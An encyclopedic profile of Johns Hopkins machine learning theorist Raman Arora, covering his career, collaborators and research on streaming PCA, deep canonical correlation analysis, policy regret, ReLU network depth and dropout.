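# Raman Arora: career and research in machine learning theory

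## Education, appointments and present role

Raman Arora is a machine learning theorist in the Department of Computer Science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2009, worked at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate institute for computer science, and had moved to Johns Hopkins by 2015. He co-wrote the 2013 paper that introduced deep canonical correlation analysis, which uses neural networks to relate two paired sets of measurements. His later work includes the theory of dropout (switching off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each training step) and machine unlearning (updating a trained model so that it no longer depends on data someone has asked to delete). Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University, who also works on machine learning theory, is a different person.

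A machine learning theorist proves theorems about learning algorithms: how much data a method needs, how long it must run, how badly an attacker can hurt it. Many of these theorems concern population risk, a model's expected error on new data from the source that produced its training data. If $f(w,z)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on an example $z$, the population risk is the average

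$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[f(w,z)]$$

over everything the source could produce. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody holds the whole source. What a programmer can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand, which Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, write as

$$\widehat{F}_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(w,z_j).$$

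Empirical risk and population risk can differ greatly. A program that stores its training examples and guesses on everything else has zero empirical risk but is useless. Much of learning theory is about finding conditions under which low empirical risk guarantees low population risk.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is training by many small corrections, each computed from one or a few examples. At step $t$ the algorithm takes an example $z_t$, finds the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance $\eta$ the other way:

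$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla f(w_t, z_t).$$

A step takes the same amount of computation whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion. SGD also has a statistical advantage. If every example is fresh, the correction points on average down the slope of the population risk, so one pass through a long stream of data is a noisy but direct way to reduce a quantity nobody can compute. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with every local minimum also a global one), the textbook guarantee is that the excess population risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so their theory needs other arguments.

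Representation learning means finding a compact description of data that is useful for later tasks, often without labels. A small image of a handwritten digit may consist of several hundred pixel values, but a few facts, such as which digit it is, how it slants and how thick the pen was, account for most of what we see. *Raman Arora*, a short profile page from the Institute for Advanced Study, describes this problem as central to his research. According to the profile, a good representation exposes the low-dimensional structure in the data, separates the factors that make examples differ, and serves more than one task. Working without labels is appealing because unlabelled data are cheap and plentiful, while labels usually require someone's time.

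### From Wisconsin to Johns Hopkins

Arora trained in signal processing. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Raman Arora* lists his thesis as "Group theoretical methods in signal processing: learning similarities, transformations and invariants" and his adviser as William A. Sethares. Neurotree's *William A. Sethares*, in another academic database, also lists him as a graduate student of Sethares in 2009. Sethares was an electrical engineer who worked on signal processing for audio, medical images and art history, and retired from Wisconsin in 2025 after nearly four decades, according to Crowley's *ECE Professor William Sethares retires* (2025).

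The thesis title is more closely related to the later work than it looks. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations of an image or shifts of a sound in time. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under all of them. A system that recognises a spoken word wherever it occurs in a recording has to find something like an invariant, a description of the signal that is unaffected by irrelevant changes. In the profile from a decade later, a representation has to meet a similar requirement. The genealogy database lists the thesis under functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions, which is a fairly abstract category for someone whose advisor was an electrical engineer.

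The years just after Arora's doctorate are poorly documented. ScholarLink's *Dr. Raman Arora*, an unsigned directory entry, lists him as a research associate at the University of Washington in Seattle and a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research in nearby Redmond, but gives no dates for either post. The entry deserves some caution because it also lists the admission requirements for a doctorate in pathobiology. The Seattle post is consistent with the affiliations of Galen Andrew and Jeff Bilmes, two of his three co-authors on *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Andrew, Arora and colleagues, 2013), who were at that university when the paper was published.

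The 2013 paper lists Arora's affiliation as TTIC, the same as that of the fourth author, Karen Livescu. The two had worked together before, as the paper cites their joint work from 2012. ScholarLink lists him at TTIC as a postdoctoral scholar and a research assistant professor, apparently in that order, though it gives no dates for these jobs either.

By 2015 Arora was at Johns Hopkins. *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning* (Wang, Arora and colleagues, 2015) lists him there, with Livescu and the first author, Weiran Wang, at TTIC and Bilmes still in Seattle. He therefore moved between the two papers, and the group kept working together. Printed affiliations date a move only roughly, because a paper can appear some months after its author has changed jobs, but they are firmer evidence than an undated directory.

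ScholarLink is again the source for his present rank, listing him as an associate professor without a year of appointment or promotion. It also links him to the university's Institute for Data-Intensive Engineering and Science and its Center for Language and Speech Processing. The link to the speech centre is plausible, since the experiments in the 2013 paper used speech recordings and the 2015 experiments included speech recognition.

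### The year at the Institute for Advanced Study

In 2019–20 Arora was a member of the School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. His profile there gives no dates, but the institute's *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning* lists him as a participant in both the autumn and the spring.

Sanjeev Arora led the special year, which is one reason readers confuse him with Raman Arora. It brought in 18 members a term, some of them postdocs, to study how optimisation and statistics were changing in response to deep learning. Members met for seminars twice a week and for an informal blackboard session, which focused in the spring on the theory of domain adaptation. This theory studies what happens when a model is used on data from a different source than its training data. Guarantees about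 population risk assume the same source for both, so they don't apply directly. A monthly series with Princeton's neuroscientists ended early because of the Covid shutdown.

The profile attributes Arora's funding to Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and the couple had given $2 million for a three-year programme in theoretical machine learning that began in 2017, according to *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning*. The Arora named in that article is Sanjeev Arora, not Raman Arora.

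### Grants

Papers from Arora's work at Johns Hopkins acknowledge public funding. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), which he wrote with Yunjuan Wang, Enayat Ullah and Poorya Mianjy, acknowledges a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), number IIS-1943251. The NSF's repository record for the paper lists the same number, but neither names the award's holder. The award is very probably Arora's, because the NSF gives CAREER awards to individual junior faculty members, and Ullah and Mianjy were his doctoral students. The paper also acknowledges the defence research agency DARPA, through its GARD programme on protecting machine learning from deception, and a spring 2022 workshop on learning and games held by the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley.

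It is less clear who the investigators were on an earlier NSF project on large-scale representation learning. The grant directory Grantome lists a $400,810 award to Princeton University for September 2015 to August 2018 without naming an investigator, and a second Grantome listing with the same abstract names neither an investigator nor an institution. The abstract describes what a representation should do in almost the same words as Arora's Institute for Advanced Study profile. The most likely explanation is that he was one of the investigators and the Princeton money went to a collaborator there, but this is an inference from the similar wording.

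The abstract clearly states the approach that runs through Arora's work on streaming data. It deals with two old methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which data vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) takes two paired sets of measurements and finds directions along which they vary together. The usual way to do PCA is to collect a dataset, compute how every measurement varies with every other, and extract the leading directions from the resulting table. With $d$ measurements per example, the table has $d^2$ entries, so a million measurements would require a trillion entries.

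The project proposed to treat the dataset as a sample from a source and to optimise for the source. As in SGD, the algorithm makes one quick update for each new example and can then discard the example. It needs to store only about $kd$ numbers to find $k$ directions. The setting is "data-laden", in the abstract's term, meaning that examples are so plentiful that computing time is the scarce resource. PCA is not a convex problem in its usual form, so the textbook guarantee for SGD does not apply. The project aimed to prove that the updates arrive at the right directions, to determine how many examples they need, and to extend the methods to deep versions and to sparse ones, which use only a few of the measurements.

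### Students and co-authors

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists three doctoral students whom Arora advised at Johns Hopkins: Tuo Zhao (2016), Teodor Marinov (2021) and Poorya Mianjy (2022). It omits a fourth, Enayat Ullah, whose own page names Arora as adviser. Ullah, now a research scientist at Meta, also took part in the special year in Princeton and in the Simons Institute's programme on learning and games. Yunjuan Wang co-authored the 2022 robustness paper, but neither source lists Wang's adviser.

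Ullah's fourteen papers with Arora between 2018 and 2024 give a fair idea of how the group works. Three of Arora's four known students, Ullah, Mianjy and Marinov, wrote the earliest paper with him, on a streaming version of PCA for curved patterns in data. Most of the others were written with a few regular collaborators outside the group.

The closest of these collaborations is with Raef Bassily, Cristóbal Guzmán and Michael Menart, who wrote four papers with Ullah and Arora from 2022 to 2024, all on optimisation under differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's output. The work with Vladimir Braverman, Nikita Ivkin, Daniel Rothchild and Ion Stoica, in 2019 and 2020, addressed a practical problem with SGD. When many machines train one model together, each has to send its corrections to the others, and a full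 correction has as many numbers as the model has parameters. They used sketching, which replaces this long list with a much shorter summary from which the largest entries can be recovered. With Austin Watkins and Thanh Nguyen-Tang, in 2023 and 2024, Arora and Ullah returned to representation learning, now for several tasks at once, and the later paper also considered adversarial attacks.

The 2021 unlearning paper came out of a connection with Adobe Research. Its other three authors, Tung Mai, Anup Rao and Ryan Rossi, worked there, and Ullah spent time there with them as an intern or visitor. Arora's earlier collaborators Livescu, Bilmes and Weiran Wang do not appear on Ullah's list. However, one of the 2022 papers on it, by Ullah and Arora alone, is about kernel canonical correlation analysis, which is related to the method Arora had worked on with those collaborators.

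Arora appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or AI governance in a talk or an interview. The closest is the opening of the 2021 paper, where Ullah and colleagues cite European and Californian privacy law as their reason for asking what deleting someone's data from a model should mean.

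## Paired data, streaming data and adaptive opponents, from 2012

In 2012, while at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Arora published work on two problems that he later pursued at Johns Hopkins: how to find structure in data that arrive one example at a time or in pairs, and how to measure a learner's performance against an opponent who reacts to the learner.

### Principal component analysis on a stream

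The streaming approach to principal component analysis (PCA) in the NSF abstract already appears in the work of Arora, Cotter and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for PCA and PLS* (2012). If the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $U$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|U^\top x\|^2,$$

the average squared length of a new example $x$ after projection onto those directions. As with population risk, a program can only estimate this average from samples.

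The batch method needs about $Td^2$ operations to fill its $d \times d$ table of second moments (the average products of each pair of measurements) from $T$ samples. SGD avoids the table by using the update

$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \eta_t\, x_t\,(x_t^\top U_t).$$

Multiplying $x_t^\top$ by $U_t$ first, as the brackets indicate, gives only $k$ numbers, and both multiplications together take about $kd$ operations, or $Tkd$ for the whole stream. With 10,000 measurements and 10 directions, this reduces the number of operations a thousandfold. The columns of $U$ gradually stop being perpendicular, and some earlier algorithms corrected them after every step. Arora and colleagues showed that the correction never changes the subspace that the columns span, so a program can apply it rarely, only to keep the arithmetic accurate.

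Some variants of this update converge to the right answer with probability 1 under certain conditions, but in 2012 their rate of convergence was unknown. SGD also needs more samples than the batch method, and nobody could prove that its lower computation per step made up for this.

The paper also introduced an incremental method, which keeps a running total of the second moments but, after each sample, discards all but the $k$ strongest directions. It takes about $Tk^2d$ operations and has no step size to tune, but it can fail. Suppose $k=1$ and the source produces $(\sqrt3, 0)$ with probability 1/3 and $(0, \sqrt2)$ with probability 2/3. The second moment is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$ along the horizontal axis and $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ along the vertical axis, so the vertical axis is the right answer.

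Each horizontal sample adds 3 to the horizontal total, and each vertical sample adds 2 to the vertical total, but the method keeps only the larger total. If the first sample is horizontal, the method stores 3. A vertical sample then brings only 2, which the method discards, and the same happens to every later vertical sample. If the first sample is vertical and the second horizontal, 3 beats 2 and the method again gets stuck on the horizontal axis. Only two vertical samples at the start, for a total of 4, are enough to keep the right axis for good. The probability of failure is therefore

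$$\frac13 + \frac23\cdot\frac13 = \frac59.$$

More data cannot correct the mistake, because the method has discarded the information needed to correct it. Arora and colleagues thought such perfectly perpendicular data was unlikely in practice, and the incremental method performed best of the streaming methods in their experiments. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, it generally came close to the optimum sooner than the batch method. The comparison with SGD was not quite even, because they made little effort to tune SGD's step sizes.

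Only one streaming method had a satisfactory guarantee, an existing algorithm by Manfred Warmuth and Dima Kuzmin. It was slow because it worked with a full $d \times d$ matrix. Arora and colleagues made it much faster by using the fact that many of the matrix's eigenvalues (the strengths of its main directions) are equal, but it was still slower than the incremental method.

### Canonical correlation analysis and Deep CCA

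The 2012 paper extended all three streaming methods to partial least squares (PLS). It did not manage this for canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method that finds projections of two paired sets of measurements that are as correlated as possible. Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, with schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores among the examples, as Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, recount. Each set of measurements is a "view" of the same thing. For views $X_1$ and $X_2$, CCA looks for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that maximise

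$$\mathrm{corr}(w_1^\top X_1,\, w_2^\top X_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma_{12} w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma_{11} w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma_{22} w_2}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are the covariance matrices within each view, and $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance matrix between the views. After the first pair of projections, CCA finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

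PLS maximises only the numerator, with the lengths of the weights fixed, so it favours measurements that vary a lot. The denominator in CCA corrects for this. Noise that affects only one view doesn't increase the correlation, however strong it is, so CCA tends to ignore it. The denominator also makes CCA hard to run on a stream. A single example gives an unbiased estimate of each average in the formula, but a ratio of these estimates is not an unbiased estimate of the ratio. SGD needs unbiased corrections, and the 2012 paper gave no good way to compute them.

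Linear projections can also miss what two views share when no weighted sum of measurements can express it. Kernel CCA allows curved functions, but the user fixes the family of functions in advance, and the exact method compares every training example with every other. In Deep CCA, Andrew and colleagues replaced the projections with two neural networks, one for each view, and trained them together.

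If the networks turn a training set into centred outputs $H_1$ and $H_2$, the program computes the covariances of these outputs and forms the matrix

$$T = \widehat\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\,\widehat\Sigma_{12}\,\widehat\Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}.$$

The objective is the total correlation

$$\mathrm{corr}(H_1,H_2) = \|T\|_{\mathrm{tr}} = \mathrm{tr}\big((T^\top T)^{1/2}\big),$$

which is the sum of the singular values of $T$. Each singular value is the correlation between one pair of output directions and is at most 1, so networks with 50 outputs can score at most 50. A small constant added to the diagonals of $\widehat\Sigma_{11}$ and $\widehat\Sigma_{22}$ keeps the inverses stable. The program then computes how $T$ changes with the outputs and passes this information back through both networks to adjust their weights.

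The first test used the left and right halves of handwritten digit images as the two views, with 392 pixels each. On 10,000 test images, linear CCA reached a total correlation of 28.0, kernel CCA 33.0 and Deep CCA 39.7. The second test used speech recordings paired with the positions of pellets attached to the speaker's lips, tongue and jaw. Deep CCA scored highest on all five splits of the data, averaging 36.6, compared with 31.5 for the better version of kernel CCA and 16.5 for linear CCA.

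Depth also helped. With 112 outputs and a roughly constant number of parameters, going from three layers to eight raised the test correlation from 80.4 to 88.6, though the eighth layer added almost nothing. Kernel CCA did slightly better on the first few directions in the speech data, so Deep CCA's advantage came from finding many correlated directions. All these tests measured correlation, and a high correlation does not guarantee that the outputs are useful for anything else.

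### Correlated autoencoders and language

In 2015 Wang and colleagues compared how useful CCA methods and autoencoders are when both views are available during training but only one is available afterwards. Autoencoders are networks trained to compress their input and then reconstruct it. A speech recogniser, for example, might learn from sound and from tongue and lip movements in the laboratory but later receive only sound.

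They also introduced a combination of the two, deep canonically correlated autoencoders (DCCAE). Each view has a network that compresses it and another that reconstructs it. Training minimises

$$-\,(\text{correlation between the compressed views}) + \lambda\,(\text{reconstruction error}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of reconstruction. As in CCA, the dimensions of each compressed view have to be uncorrelated with one another. A variant called CorrAE drops this requirement.

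In the digit task, the first view was a rotated digit. The second was a different image of the same digit covered in random noise, so the digit's identity was the only thing the views shared. The speech task used recordings from 47 speakers and measured errors in recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech. An extended version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives these error rates:

| Features | Digit errors (%) | Phone errors (%) |
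|---|---:|---:|
| Original data | 13.1 | 34.8 |
| Linear CCA | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| Autoencoder that reconstructs both views | 11.9 | 29.0 |
| CorrAE | 12.9 | 30.6 |
| Kernel CCA, better of two approximations | 4.5 | 26.0 |
| Deep CCA | 2.9 | 24.8 |
| DCCAE | 2.2 | 24.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the correlation objective. Reconstruction adds little, and the best value of $\lambda$ was small in both tasks. This makes sense for the digits, since a network that reconstructs an image must keep its angle of rotation, which is irrelevant to the digit's identity. CorrAE's poor results show that requiring uncorrelated dimensions matters a great deal. Without this requirement, several dimensions can repeat the same information. In speech, the gap between Deep CCA and DCCAE is tiny compared with the standard deviation across groups of speakers, which was about four percentage points.

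The same methods apply to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Wang and colleagues used the English and German embeddings of 36,000 word pairs as the two views, and checked whether the new English embeddings matched people's judgements of similarity better. DCCAE raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 45.0 to 49.1 (out of 100) on adjective–noun phrases. On verb–object phrases, DCCAE raised it from 39.1 to 43.2, but the autoencoder that reconstructed both views reached 44.6. English embeddings evidently contain useful information that German ones lack, and a pure correlation objective discards it.

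Arora also worked with Adrian Benton on embeddings of Twitter users, whose posts and social connections provide several views of the same person. In 2017 they and others published deep generalised CCA, which extends Deep CCA to three or more views.

### Recognition, cost and collapse

Deep CCA was a runner-up for the Test of Time award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, ten years after it was published there, according to *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells, 2023). Later methods in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, use similar objectives. In these methods, the two views are often altered copies of one image, and a network learns to produce similar outputs for both. Chapman and colleagues showed that VICReg, a popular method of this kind, is in effect a version of Deep CCA, though it may leave some output dimensions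 redundant.

Training Deep CCA took a lot of computation because the total correlation depends on the whole training set at once and does not split into a sum over examples. The same property had made CCA hard to adapt to streaming data. In 2013 Andrew and colleagues got much better results by processing all the data at every step than by using small batches. Wang and colleagues later found that batches worked if they were large enough. On one speaker's test data, training in batches reached a total correlation of 89.6 out of 112, against 83.7 for training on all the data at once. With 100 or 200 examples per batch, the correlation soon stopped rising and stayed low. Even with large batches, the average update did not match the one computed from all the data.

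Chapman and colleagues removed this bias by changing the objective. They minimise

$$-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C + \|V\|_F^2,$$

where $C$ is the total covariance between the views' outputs, $V$ is the total covariance within them, and $\|V\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $V$. There is no ratio left. The remaining difficulty is the square, because the average of a squared estimate is larger than the square of its average. They solve this by estimating $V$ twice, from two independent batches, and multiplying the two estimates together. On the split digits, the older batch method broke down when a batch had fewer examples than the 50 output dimensions, while the new one kept working. They also applied the idea to PLS and analysed 582,565 genetic variants and 82 brain measurements from 33,333 people on an ordinary laptop.

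Training Deep CCA for too long causes a different problem. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Model Collapse in Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis by Noise Regularization*, found that its outputs become useful early in training and then get much worse for the tasks that use them. Stopping early helps, but it is hard to know when to stop. The researchers suspect that the decline happens because the networks' weights become redundant, with many doing nearly the same job. On synthetic data, the first-layer weights did become more redundant between the 100th and 1,200th passes, as performance fell. That fits the hypothesis, but the redundancy could also be a symptom of some other cause.

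To prevent the collapse, they feed random noise through the networks alongside the data. A linear projection that loses no information leaves the total correlation between data and noise unchanged, so they penalise a network when this correlation changes. The penalty prevented the collapse in their experiments, and it also works with deep generalised CCA. Their proof covers only a single square matrix of weights, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

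Karakasis and Saad describe a more basic limitation. A flexible enough pair of networks can produce highly correlated outputs from two views that have nothing real in common. Inferring a common cause from high correlation therefore requires further assumptions about the data. The 2013 experiments partly guarded against this problem by measuring correlation on unseen examples, which exposes agreement that comes from memorising the training set.

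### Policy regret

The work on paired and streaming data assumes that the source of the data stays the same whatever the learner does. This is often false when the data come from people or other programs. A trader's orders, for example, move prices and prompt competitors to respond. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) asked how to judge a learner whose actions affect the data it receives.

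Their setting is a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner chooses an action $X_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on all its actions so far. It sees this loss but not what other actions would have cost. The standard measure of performance, external regret, compares the learner's total loss with

$$\min_y\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

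This comparison describes an impossible situation in which the learner plays $y$ in every round while the opponent reacts to the actions the learner actually took. A learner can even exploit the mismatch to keep external regret low while performing badly. Suppose some action leads the opponent to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, its total loss is close to the maximum, but so is the loss of every alternative in the comparison.

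Policy regret is a learner's loss compared with that of the best fixed action, counting how the opponent would have reacted to that action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

A learner does well if this grows more slowly than $T$, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

No learner can guarantee this against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner's first action is $y$ with probability $p > 0$. The opponent sets the loss to 0 in the first round. If the first action was $y$, it sets the loss to 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise it keeps the loss at 0. The learner's expected loss is about $pT$, while playing any other fixed action throughout would have given a loss of 0. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$. External regret is zero in the same game,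 because changing a later action would have made no difference.

Now suppose the opponent remembers only the last $m$ actions. The cost of switching between actions, such as a fee for changing suppliers, is an example with $m=1$. For this case Arora and colleagues gave a simple way to convert an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm chooses an action, repeats it for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and learns only from the average loss over the block. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent remembers nothing but the current action, so the losses are exactly what they would be if the learner had always played it. If the ordinary algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the converted one has policy regret of at most

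$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Long blocks give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, which raises the first term. Short blocks raise the second term, because the misleading rounds at the start of each block make up a larger share of the game. For standard algorithms, $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, so blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds balance the two terms and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt T$ bound.

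In 2012, it was an open question whether a better algorithm existed. Dekel and other co-authors settled it in 2014 with a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018).

In the 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues proved that, against some opponents, low regret of one kind forces high regret of the other. For example, in one possible game, repeating the same action always earns 1/2, while switching after two identical actions earns 1 but leaves the next round with nothing. A learner who never switches has no policy regret, since every other fixed action would also have earned 1/2 a round. Its external regret is large, because in each round a switch would apparently have earned 1.

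The conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, because each player then has low policy regret as well. An algorithm is stable if a few recent moves by the opponent barely change its behaviour. Several common algorithms meet both conditions. The paper also described where play ends up if both players have low policy regret, which it called a policy equilibrium. Traditional equilibria are defined by whether a player could gain by changing strategy while everyone else carries on as before, whereas a policy equilibrium takes into account how the others would react.

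*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extended the idea to Markov games, in which both players' actions also change the state of the game. One of its examples is a government that sets taxes while citizens respond, perhaps by moving elsewhere. The learner now chooses a policy, which gives an action for every state and step, and plays many episodes of the game.

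Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough, because even an opponent that remembers nothing may change its behaviour arbitrarily between episodes, and the number of episodes needed can then grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Fixing the opponent's rule for responding to policies does not help either, because the learner may have to try almost every policy. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps per episode, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion.

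Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore added the assumption that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. Playing one policy then reveals something about many others. Against an opponent with limited memory, a fixed response rule and consistent behaviour, their algorithms achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$. This improves on $T^{2/3}$ without contradicting the 2014 lower bound, which applies when the losses can change from round to round. If the opponent remembers more than one policy, the bound gets worse when some states are reachable but very rare. The guarantee also depends heavily on consistency, which a real opponent may lack. For example, a small rise in a tax rate might make many citizens move at once.

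## Neural networks, dropout and attacks: work at Johns Hopkins from 2016

At Johns Hopkins, Arora began to study neural networks themselves, starting with which functions they can compute.

### What rectified linear units compute

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies $\sigma(t) = \max\{0,t\}$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU network arranges these units in hidden layers between the input and the output. Adding the units' functions together, or feeding one into another, always gives a continuous piecewise linear function, whose graph consists of finitely many flat pieces that join without gaps.

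Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved the converse. Some ReLU network computes every continuous piecewise linear function of $n$ inputs exactly, and it needs at most $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers. The proof uses an older theorem by Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun, which writes any such function as sums and differences of maxima, each over at most $n+1$ linear functions. One hidden layer can find the larger of two numbers, because

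$$\max\{x,y\} = \sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) + \sigma(y-x).$$

A network can therefore find a maximum as in a knockout tournament, with each layer halving the number of candidates. With 7 inputs there are at most 8 candidates, so three layers are enough.

Extra depth can also greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. With one hidden layer, a function of one input with $p$ pieces needs at least $p-1$ units. In a deeper network, each layer can fold the output of the previous one into a zigzag, so $k$ layers of $w$ units can produce $w^k$ pieces. For every $k$, Arora and colleagues constructed functions that a network with $k^2$ hidden layers can compute using $k^3$ units in total. A network with $k$ hidden layers needs at least $\tfrac12 k^{k+1} - 1$ units to compute the same functions. For $k=10$, 1,000 units are enough with 100 hidden layers, but a network with 10 hidden layers needs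 at least about 50 billion. They designed these functions to be hard for shallow networks, so the theorem does not show that practical tasks need depth.

The paper also gave an exact training algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and a convex loss. SGD can settle on a poor solution because the loss is not convex in the network's weights. The exact algorithm avoids this by using the fact that each unit divides the training examples into those that activate it and those for which it outputs 0. Once these divisions and the signs of the output weights are fixed, finding the best remaining weights is a convex problem. The algorithm solves this problem for every possible combination and keeps the best answer. With $D$ examples, $n$ inputs and $w$ units, it takes time

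$$O\big(2^w D^{nw}\,\mathrm{poly}(D,n,w)\big).$$

This is polynomial in the number of examples if $n$ and $w$ are fixed, but far too slow in practice. With 1,000 examples, 10 inputs and 5 units, $D^{nw}$ is already $10^{150}$. No algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on $n$ unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The algorithm also minimises only the empirical risk, so its answer may have a high population risk.

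### How many layers are necessary

The 2016 paper left open whether any function needs as many layers as the tournament uses. Mukherjee and Basu, who co-wrote it, proved in 2017 that the maximum of three numbers needs two hidden layers. Basu, Christoph Hertrich and two others later conjectured that the tournament was optimal, and Hertrich and other colleagues proved this for networks whose weights are all whole numbers.

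Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) disproved the general conjecture in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. A tournament only compares numbers, but a network can also add and subtract between layers without extra depth. Their formula adds five terms, subtracts four others and halves the result. If the fifth number $x_5$ is the largest, every term equals $2x_5$, so the formula gives $(5-4)\cdot 2x_5/2 = x_5$. If another number is the largest, one term equals twice that number and the other eight cancel in pairs.

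Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) then extended the result to 12 numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, using computers to find similar formulas by solving large systems of linear equations. Basu returned to the problem with Zhimao Wang, and they independently found formulas for up to eight numbers in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026). Their system for eight numbers had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, which settled the question.

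| Work | Largest maximum with two hidden layers | Layers sufficient for $n$ inputs | Example: $n=100$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | 4 numbers | $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ | 7 |
| Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | 5 numbers | $\lceil\log_3(n-1)\rceil+1$ | 6 |
| Rueß and colleagues, July 2026 | 12 numbers | $\lceil\log_6\frac{n+1}{2}\rceil+1$ | 4 |
| Brunck and colleagues, October 2026 | any | 2 | 2 |

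The proof translates functions into solids. The maximum of $n+1$ numbers corresponds to an $n$-dimensional simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron. One hidden layer can build slanted boxes, and a second can join a box to a point to make a pyramid. Cutting a solid into pieces requires no extra layers, because the network can add and subtract the corresponding functions at its output. Brunck and colleagues showed how to combine pyramids into a simplex, apart from some lower-dimensional leftovers. These reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, which the network can already compute by induction. The weights have to include fractions, so the result does not contradict the earlier theorem, which applies to whole-number weights.

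A network with only two hidden layers can need an enormous number of units. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a more direct construction for the maximum of $N$ numbers, found with AI coding tools and the proof checker Lean. The first layer has about $N^2/2$ units, and the second has at most $2^{O(N\log N)}$. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas a tournament needs only about 30 units in four layers. A smaller two-layer network may exist, but the known constructions fit the 2016 finding that depth can save units.

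All these results concern exact computation. A network with just one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, which is enough for most practical purposes.

### Dropout as a penalty

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. It switches off random units during training to stop units from relying too heavily on one another. Dropout worked well, but its effect on the final network was unclear. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018), Mianjy, Arora and Vidal studied this effect in a network with one hidden layer and no ReLUs, whose output is therefore a linear function of its input.

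Suppose that training keeps each unit with probability $\theta$ and divides the output by $\theta$, so that the average output stays the same. Let $v_i$ be the incoming weights of unit $i$ and $u_i$ its outgoing weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the squared loss averaged over the random switching is

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sum_i \|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2.$$

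Dropout therefore adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the variance that the switching adds to the output.

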